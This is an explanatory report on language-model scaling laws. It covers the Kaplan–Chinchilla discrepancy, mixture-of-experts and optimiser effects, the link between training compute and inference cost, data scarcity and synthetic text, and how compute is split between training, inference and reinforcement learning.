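For a given amount of training compute, loss rises only slightly if a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum, so developers can choose its size for other reasons. Those who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more tokens than the rule suggests, because it is cheaper to run. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The small difference in loss also means that a forecaster cannot infer a model's size very precisely from its training compute, even if the developer was trying to minimise loss.

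### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Hoffmann's 0.50 lead to very different model sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every run, so in their shorter runs the learning rate had hardly fallen by the time they measured the loss.

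Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it explains little of the discrepancy. They copied Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time. They started from Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.

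| Set-up | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84–0.86 |
| Counting the arithmetic of the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate during each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

Kaplan's count of operations left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. That layer accounts for little of the arithmetic in a large model but up to 90% in a very small one, so leaving it out distorts the trend. Kaplan's *warm-up*, the opening part of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, so the small models warmed up for too long. Kaplan also used the same large batch size, the amount of text behind each update,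 for all models, which left time for only a few hundred updates on small training budgets.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute more of the difference to parameter counting. Kaplan's count excluded the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word. Pearce and Song excluded the same parameters from the Chinchilla formula, simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

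The two explanations overlap, because the embedding table and the last layer are the same size and both make up a large part of a small model. The papers disagree about how much the training settings contributed. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence that the settings mattered, because they used larger models and many more runs. Both papers still conclude that Kaplan's exponent came from studying small models with a method that distorts results at that scale, and that the correct exponent is about 0.5.

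Pearce and Song also explain why loss seemed to fall so slowly with compute (C) in Kaplan and colleagues' results, as C^(−0.05). Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss, including the part (E) that no amount of compute can remove. Subtracting E first gives a much faster rate of C^(−0.18) for the reducible part.

### Mixture-of-experts models and better data

DeepMind fitted its law to *dense* models, which use every parameter for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't obvious whether N should count all parameters or only those active for a given token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, argues that the dense laws don't apply directly to these models, partly because the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total grows.

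Other work keeps more of the original law. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the Chinchilla formula with active parameters as N, but lets the constants and exponents depend on the number of experts. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), concludes that developers should increase training data and active parameters together, and that adding experts mainly changes the constants. If so, data and active parameters should still grow in equal proportion, but the best ratio of tokens to active parameters may differ from 20.

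The ratio of tokens to parameters in a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on whether N counts total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run used 22 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that varied the number of experts while keeping compute fixed. Accuracy on reasoning tasks was highest at around 20 tokens per total parameter, while performance on tasks that rely on memory kept improving as total parameters increased. DeepSeek-V3's 22 tokens per total parameter fits the reasoning result, but one model and one set of experiments are not enough to establish a new rule.

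The quality of the training text also changes the best split between model size and training data. Czech and colleagues collected published exponents for how the best model size grows with compute, including 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58, which DeepSeek measured on three different datasets. These small differences matter over a long extrapolation. If compute rises from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, the best model size grows 63-fold with the lowest exponent and about 200-fold with the highest. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a term for data quality to the formula, since a billion good tokens can be far more useful than a billion noisy ones.

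The formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once. A Chinchilla-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP needs 16 to 18 trillion tokens, and developers without that much good text have to repeat some of what they have. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual fix, which replaces D with a smaller "effective" number of tokens because the model learns less from each repetition than from the one before.

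### Newer optimisers

Hoffmann and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which remained the standard for years. Some developers now use a newer optimiser, Muon. If Muon only lowers the constants in the formula, it saves the same share of compute at every scale. If it changes the exponents, the share saved grows or shrinks as models get larger, and forecasts based on AdamW become less accurate.

Most of the evidence suggests that Muon reduces the compute needed by a constant factor. In experiments in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 1.55 times less compute, and loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for both. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published results, including a study in which Muon gave a steady 1.3- to 1.4-fold saving without changing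 the rate at which loss fell with compute.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), however, fits the Chinchilla formula separately to each optimiser, and the fits predict that Muon will do worse than AdamW by the time a model has 7 billion parameters. The predicted difference in loss is only about 0.002, which is smaller than the average error of either fit. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) shows that separate fits are numerically unstable, because very different sets of constants describe the same runs almost equally well. Using the same exponents for every optimiser gives more stable results. Whether Muon keeps its advantage at scale isn't fully settled. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which the advantage shrank to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters and another in which Muon needed only 52% of AdamW's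 compute at a much larger scale.

### Whether size and data act separately

The Chinchilla formula adds the size term and the data term together, so the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on how much text the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on two sets of training runs, one of them their own. They found that increasing both quantities together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. They therefore added one more exponent, k:

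L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. The main fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. On DeepMind's original measurements and on a set of runs trained on code, k was closer to 1 and the new formula did about as well as the Chinchilla formula.

The ordinary Chinchilla formula was accurate to about 0.8% within the range of the runs used for fitting, but it did worse outside that range. Its average error on the three largest runs in the paper's own set was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula. At a loss of about 2, a 5% error is about 0.1, more than the entire reducible loss that the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

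The derivation of the best split still works with the extra exponent, because whatever minimises the sum inside the brackets also minimises the loss. But the fitted values of α and β are different, so the recommended sizes are too. The best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows on one dataset and rises on the other. Videau and colleagues calculate that for the largest runs, the ratios given by the two formulas can differ by a factor of 100, which means the parameter counts differ by a factor of ten. Neither formula has been tested much at that scale, since the runs used for fitting stopped at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

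The new formula also lowers the estimate of E, the floor on loss, in one case from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the floor is close to zero. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so a low floor that models approach slowly fits the data about as well as a higher floor that they approach quickly. Forecasts of how far loss can fall with more compute depend heavily on which is right.

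## How training compute determines running cost

Three relations together turn a training budget into a running cost: training takes about 6ND operations, the lowest loss comes at about 20 training tokens per parameter, and running the model takes about 2N operations per token. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives

C = 120N², so N = √(C/120)

f = 2N = √(C/30)

D = 20N = √(10C/3)

The cost per token therefore grows as the square root of training compute, so a hundredfold increase in training compute makes each token ten times more expensive. The other factor of ten goes into more training text, which doesn't add to the cost of running the model. Under Kaplan's older rule, which put most of the extra compute into model size, the same increase would have made each token 29 times more expensive.

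| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per token | Tokens the training compute could process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 7.0 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^12 |
| 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 5.5 × 10^13 |
| 10^28 | 9.1 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 5.5 × 10^14 |
| 10^30 | 9.1 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 5.5 × 10^15 |

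### Why a trained model is cheap to run

The last column of the table comes from dividing training compute by the cost of a token:

C / f = 6ND / 2N = 3D

The compute used to train a model could therefore process three times as much text as the model was trained on. N cancels, so this holds for a model of any size. It also holds for a mixture-of-experts model if N means active parameters throughout. The Chinchilla rule matters only because it makes D so large.

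For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, D is 18 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words. Running the finished model for a million tokens uses about one 55-millionth of the training compute.

Larger models use more compute per token, but a smaller fraction of their training compute, because f/C = 1/√(30C). As training compute rises from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, the compute per token rises by a factor of 100, while its share of the training compute falls by a factor of 100. So a developer that can afford the training run can also afford to run a great many copies.

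The identity gives 3D tokens of output for the same number of operations as training. If chips run at about 30% of peak speed in training and 17% while generating text, the same chip time as training would produce about 1.7D tokens.

### The square root in published models

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found a similar pattern without assuming the Chinchilla rule. For language models published since 2012, the compute for inference on one token is usually close to the square root of the training compute, though with a lot of variation. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the square root of which is 5.5 × 10^11, and it takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token to run.

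The formula for a Chinchilla-optimal model has the same exponent but a smaller constant: √(C/30) is √C divided by about 5.5. The gap comes from the number of training tokens per parameter. If a developer uses τ tokens per parameter, then C = 6τN² and

f = √(2/(3τ)) × √C

The constant equals one only when τ is two thirds, which is far less text than Chinchilla used.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | FLOP per token ÷ √C |
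|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (active parameters) | 400 | 0.04 |

Villalobos and Atkinson's data come from 2022, when most large models were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, so it makes sense that their constant was close to one. For a modern training run of 10^26 FLOP, their rule of thumb gives 10^13 FLOP per token, which is more than five times the Chinchilla-optimal figure and about 25 times the figure for a model with DeepSeek-V3's ratio.

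### Dense models, the best split and the rest of the training bill

The formula f = √(C/30) rests on four assumptions that can each fail: the model is dense, compute is split optimally between parameters and text, there is enough text to train on, and pretraining uses almost all of the training compute.

The formula assumes a dense model. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, needs about a quarter of the 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token that the formula predicts from its pretraining compute. If the best number of training tokens per active parameter is the same at every scale, the compute per token of mixture-of-experts models still grows as the square root of training compute, but with a smaller constant.

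The corrected Chinchilla fit is consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 training tokens per parameter. For a given amount of training compute, the compute needed to run the model varies with the inverse square root of this ratio, so the tenfold range in the ratio produces only about a threefold range in compute per token. For a training run of 10^30 FLOP, that range is 1.3 to 4.1 × 10^14 FLOP per token. The formula overestimates compute per token for models that developers deliberately train on more tokens per parameter than the best ratio.

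The formula assumes that pretraining uses nearly all of the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, cites reports that developers could soon spend as much compute on the stages after pretraining as on pretraining. If a model's 10^26 FLOP divides equally, pretraining gets 5 × 10^25, and the formula gives 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per token instead of 1.8 × 10^12. This correction is small, but the split could shift much further away from pretraining. DeepMind spent roughly a hundred times as much compute on simulated games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, as on training the network. A language model whose training compute was divided that way would need only about a tenth of the FLOP per token that the formula predicts.

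These departures make a model cheaper to run than the formula suggests. Long contexts make it more expensive, and a shortage of training text would too.

### How much text there is

A Chinchilla-optimal run of 10^30 FLOP needs about 1,800 trillion tokens. The largest text datasets that developers have disclosed contain about 15 trillion.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much text people have written. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, which at four bytes per token gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that varies each number gives 510 trillion. For the whole web, including private platforms and messages, the paper starts instead from how much the average internet user writes.

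| Source of text | Tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

Much of this text is spam, duplicates or otherwise useless. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. They then increased their estimate of the stock by at most a factor of five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. A 2024 summary by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, also called *Will we run out of data?*, estimates the resulting *effective stock* at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. A run of 10^30 FLOP would need six times as many tokens as the central estimate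 and nearly twice as many as the upper end.

Rearranged, the formula gives the largest Chinchilla-optimal run that a stock of D tokens allows, C = 0.3D². For 300 trillion tokens, the limit is 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Because D is squared, the tenfold range in the stock becomes a hundredfold range in compute, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to grow to about 400 trillion tokens by 2028, which would allow a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

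A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of the effective stock of 300 trillion. Mixture-of-experts models use up the stock with less compute. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 80 trillion tokens, and a run of about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP would need the whole stock. The best ratio for larger mixture-of-experts models is unknown, but text could become scarce well before 10^28 FLOP.

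Images and video might provide more training data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, estimated that the internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in quality, repetition and the number of tokens per image, Epoch AI estimated 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens, enough for runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. A 10^30 FLOP run falls within that range, but the top of the range assumes 100 tokens per image, a stock that doubles by 2030 and ten passes through the data. It is also uncertain how much a model learns about law or programming from video.

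Private messages and social media posts are also large sources of text, with around a quadrillion tokens each. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers could use much of it, because doing so would violate users' privacy and the data is split among competing companies.

### What happens to running cost when text runs out

If a developer keeps adding compute after D has reached its limit, all of it has to go into model size:

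N = C / 6D, so f = C / 3D

Once D stops growing, the compute needed per token rises in proportion to training compute instead of its square root. If D is fixed at 300 trillion tokens, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would produce a model with about 560 trillion parameters that needs 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP per token, six times the figure in the first table.

This model would also predict text worse than one trained on enough data. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that matching the loss of an unconstrained run of 10^30 FLOP with only 300 trillion tokens would take about ten times the training compute and produce a model that costs about fifty times as much per token to run. These factors are rough because the formula's constants come from runs tens of millions of times smaller. Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar view in 2024, calculating that enlarging models on a fixed dataset could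 deliver gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of normal scaling before progress levelled off.

### Repeating the same text

Repeating training text can't make up the shortfall on its own, because the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition. If about 100 trillion tokens of good text are unique, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would have to go through them 18 times.

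Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly repetition loses its value. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on fresh text and on repeated text, then worked out how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. In a second pass, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token fell to one half after about

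2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes, which is five or six at 20 tokens per parameter.

Their results also support the square-root relation when text is moderately scarce. With a fixed pool of unique text, the best model size and the best number of passes over the text both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so the best ratio of training tokens to parameters barely changed. With 500 million unique tokens, loss stopped improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and extra compute beyond that made the model worse within the range they tested.

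*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that grows with the number of passes over the data and with model size relative to unique text, because large models memorise text they have already seen. Above a certain compute budget, the best choice is a larger model and fewer passes than the Chinchilla formula gives. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a lower perplexity, 17.7 against 20.4, but it takes three times as many operations per token. Stronger weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero, cut the penalty by about 70%, so better training methods can postpone the switch to larger models.

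These experiments used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the Chinchilla formula cannot represent memorisation. Bryant's replacement formula gives the Chinchilla split when data is free, and smaller datasets with more passes over them as data gets more expensive.

### Generating more text

A model can also write new training text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model paraphrase each document up to 16 times and trained other models on the results. Training on paraphrases helped more than repeating the original text when models were small and text was scarce, but the benefit shrank as models grew. Qin and colleagues extrapolated from models of up to 600 million parameters to conclude that paraphrasing stops helping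 at about 7 billion. That is a long extrapolation, and a stronger paraphrasing model might add more than a change of wording.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that training on text a model generated specifically to suit the model being trained gave better results than simply repeating the existing data. Generating this text took 27% of the total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion.

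Epoch AI expected generating training text for frontier models to take more compute, and the 3D identity shows why. Suppose the generator was trained with a tenth of the new model's training compute. By the square-root relation, it uses about a third as much compute per token as the new model. Epoch AI assumed that the generator would have to reason at ten times the normal length to write text good enough for the new model, so each training token would take about 3f to generate. Training on that token also takes 3f, so generating the text would take about as much compute as training on it.

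If so, a run with 10^30 FLOP for pretraining would need about 2 × 10^30 FLOP in total, and running the model would still take 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP per token instead of six times as much. The calculation assumes that synthetic text is as useful as human text. That seems most plausible in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can start to produce bland and unrealistic text, although mixing in human writing reduces this.

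## Trading training compute against running cost

A Chinchilla-optimal model has the lowest loss for its training compute, but its developer also pays for every token the model handles afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss. It costs more to train but less per token to run, so it is cheaper overall if people use it enough.

### Minimising compute over a model's lifetime

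Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far a developer should go. Let I be the number of tokens, input and output together, that the model will process during its lifetime. The developer chooses N and D to minimise

6ND + 2NI

while the loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, stays at a fixed value. The total is lowest when

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + I/3D)

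If nobody uses the model, I is zero and the equation reduces to the condition for the Chinchilla split. The added term, I/(3D), is the model's lifetime inference compute divided by its training compute. As it grows, the optimal model gets smaller and is trained on more text. The equation has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 5 trillion tokens:

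| | Chinchilla split | Lowest lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Inference compute (2NI) | 3.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Total | 5.8 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^23 |

Training takes 15% more compute, running the model takes 45% less per token, and total compute falls by 16%. When a model will process far fewer tokens than it trained on, the Chinchilla split already comes close to minimizing total compute.

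Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants, which overstate the best number of tokens per parameter. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, all the models below reach the same loss as a Chinchilla-optimal run of 10^26 FLOP:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | FLOP per token | Total for 10 trillion lifetime tokens | Total for 500 trillion lifetime tokens |
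|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 11 × 10^26 |
| 500 billion | 43 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| 350 billion | 95 trillion | 2.0 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| 250 billion | 320 trillion | 4.8 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^11 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^26 |
| 200 billion | 1,300 trillion | 16 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^11 | 16 × 10^26 | 18 × 10^26 |

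Halving the cost per token takes only about 28% more training compute, but halving it again takes nearly four times as much. Below about 150 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the size term alone exceeds the target. The available text would run out before that size, since a model with 200 billion parameters would need over four times the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens.

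Chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training, so a developer who counts dollars instead of operations has more reason to choose a small model. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of peak speed in training and 1% in generation. Under those assumptions, the best replacement for the 30-billion-parameter model has only 8.6 billion parameters and costs 58% less in total. But 1% is very low, and at the 17% that Erdil calculated for H100s serving Llama 3 70B, the saving would be close to the original 16%.

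The method also requires the developer to predict demand before training starts, and it assumes that demand doesn't depend on the model's size. Smaller models respond faster, so they may attract more use.

### How far overtraining works

The Chinchilla law was fitted almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Harm de Vries, whose earlier analysis Sardana and colleagues cite, had suggested that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla-optimal size could never catch up with the optimal one, however much text it was trained on.

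Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Only the smallest model was trained on as many as 10,000. Its loss was still falling at that point, although each further reduction took far more text than the last. Average scores on a set of question-answering and reasoning tests improved as the loss fell.

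The experiments also showed that a law fitted only to ordinary runs overestimates the benefit of extra text. When Sardana and colleagues refitted the formula with progressively longer runs, the predicted curves became flatter. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the smallest model well. The models with the fewest parameters in the table for 10^26 FLOP would therefore probably need even more text than the formula gives.

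Meta's Llama models show how developers moved in this direction. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama on 1 trillion tokens and its Llama 2 successor on 2 trillion. It trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind had used less compute to train Chinchilla, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

According to the refitted formula, a Chinchilla-optimal model could have matched Llama 3 8B's loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, but it would have had about 34 billion parameters and needed four times as much compute per token to run. Llama 3 8B's savings in running compute offset its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, which would add up to 11 trillion in under four months. The real break-even point is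 probably later, because the formula overestimates the performance of models trained on so much text per parameter.

### Other techniques for exchanging compute

Overtraining is one of several ways to exchange training compute for inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far each method can go before saving 1% of one kind of compute takes more than 6% extra of the other, which was their threshold for a bad exchange.

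| Technique | Saving | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 5 times less inference | 16 times more training | Language models |
| Pruning | about 10 times less inference | about 10 times more training | Image models |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 10 times less training | 28 times more inference | Programming problems |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000 times less training | 1,000,000 times more inference | Programming problems |

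The limit for overtraining agrees with the table for 10^26 FLOP, in which cutting the model to a fifth of its size takes 16 times the training compute.

*Pruning* removes the parameters that matter least. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer trains a model, sets the smallest weights to zero, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each time until only a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. For the largest models they had data on, pruning cut inference compute tenfold and took about five times the training compute. But those models may have been too big for their training data, in which case pruning would save less on harder tasks.

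*Repeated sampling* has the model attempt a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and 300 attempts have a 95% chance. When attempts are easy to check, for example by running a program against automatic tests, a user can go through them until one passes. A smaller model can then make up for its lower success rate with more attempts.

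The figure of a million for tasks where solutions are easy to check is much less certain than the others. Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extrapolating results for AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, over twice the range of the data. In similar data from Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, accuracy stopped improving after a certain number of attempts even though solutions were easy to check.

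When attempts are hard to check, a few must be chosen for submission without knowing which are right. In AlphaCode's results with ten submissions per problem, selection errors meant that extra attempts eventually stopped helping. Within that limit, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27 FLOP on such problems, but would use about 28 times as much compute per answer.

The effects of some techniques add up when they are combined. In data on the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that changing the model size and searching through more possible moves together gave almost the sum of the two separate tradeoffs. Overtraining and pruning probably don't combine well, because both work by reducing the number of parameters. They expected combinations to save up to a factor of about 100 to 1,000, and more only where checking takes little compute. Savings might be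 smaller on tasks that don't break down into steps. On most language tasks, they expected extra inference to replace only about a factor of ten in training compute.

### Why spending might split about evenly

Developers can shift compute between training and inference, so they should keep doing so until further shifts save nothing. Erdil used this reasoning in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* to argue that the two should take similar amounts of compute.

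Suppose a developer can cut inference compute tenfold, with no loss of quality, by using ten times as much training compute. If it now uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, it could switch to 10 and 10, reducing the total from 101 to 20, the lowest this tradeoff allows.

In general, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β allows the developer to divide inference compute by 10^α. Starting from training compute T and inference compute J, a shift of size t changes the total to

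T × 10^(βt) + J × 10^(−αt)

If the starting point minimizes total compute, a tiny shift between training and running leaves the total unchanged, so βT = αJ. Training should then take a share α/(α + β) of the compute. With the limits for overtraining, α is 0.7 and β is 1.2, so training's share is 37%. This is close to the 36% for the model with the lowest lifetime compute in the 500-trillion-token column, which has 350 billion parameters. One side would take ten times as much compute as the other only if the exchange rate were ten to one.

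The argument works only if developers can trade training compute against inference compute near the point where they already operate. It also assumes that they know future demand and want to minimise total compute. Erdil thought it would most likely fail if developers had already exhausted the ways of saving on inference, because inference could then dominate and more training compute would not reduce it. He also noted that compute gets cheaper over time, which favours using it later, on inference.

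The early evidence fitted fairly well. OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. A model of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, each taking three times as much compute, which is equivalent to producing about 30 trillion. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites reports that inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and 65% for a Meta language model in 2022. Transformer cites an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

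More recently, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Inference therefore probably takes far more compute than the final runs do. The even split can still hold if "training" includes experiments and if the compute for experiments rises in proportion to the final run, because the derivation works for any compute that scales this way. It is unclear whether experiments do.

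### How reasoning models changed the exchange

In their 2023 report, Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers have since made it central to their best models, and it changes both training compute and running cost.

The compute needed to run a task now depends on how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. The Chinchilla-optimal model for a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, not counting the extra attention compute for the longer text. About 500 million such answers would use as much compute as the training run. A laboratory could easily run the model this way on a few thousand hard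 problems, but a free service with hundreds of millions of users could not do so for every question.

Reinforcement learning adds training compute that the Chinchilla formula leaves out. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, the method DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model has the model generate several answers to each question, which means much of the training compute is inference. If generating and training on a token together take 8N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, then 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model would be enough for about 125 million answers of 10,000 tokens each.

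Pretraining loss reflects neither change, which is why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 could score so differently at nearly the same loss. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of gains to the later stages of training.

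*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Longer thinking probably accounts for some of it too. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once but for longer thinking every time someone uses the model.

### Ord's estimates

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord analysed results that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. He concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold typically gives the same gain as scaling up inference compute 100-fold.

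The estimate comes mainly from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half as much. Raising the score from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would thus take about 10,000 times as much of it. Ord found a similar pattern in o3's training curve and in comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5.

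Extra pretraining is the most efficient of the three by this measure. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly the step between successive generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4, would take about 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the reinforcement learning. His *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes the poor returns to reinforcement learning giving the model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining. In pretraining the model learns from every token, whereas a pass or fail at the end of an attempt gives it one piece of feedback for thousands of tokens.

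Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first, because developers had started with so little of it. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises total training compute by only 9% and, on Ord's ratio, gives the same gain as letting the model reason for about three times as long. The next factor of ten nearly doubles total training compute, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Ord concluded that such increases would soon be impractical and that most further gains from this approach would require many more reasoning tokens.

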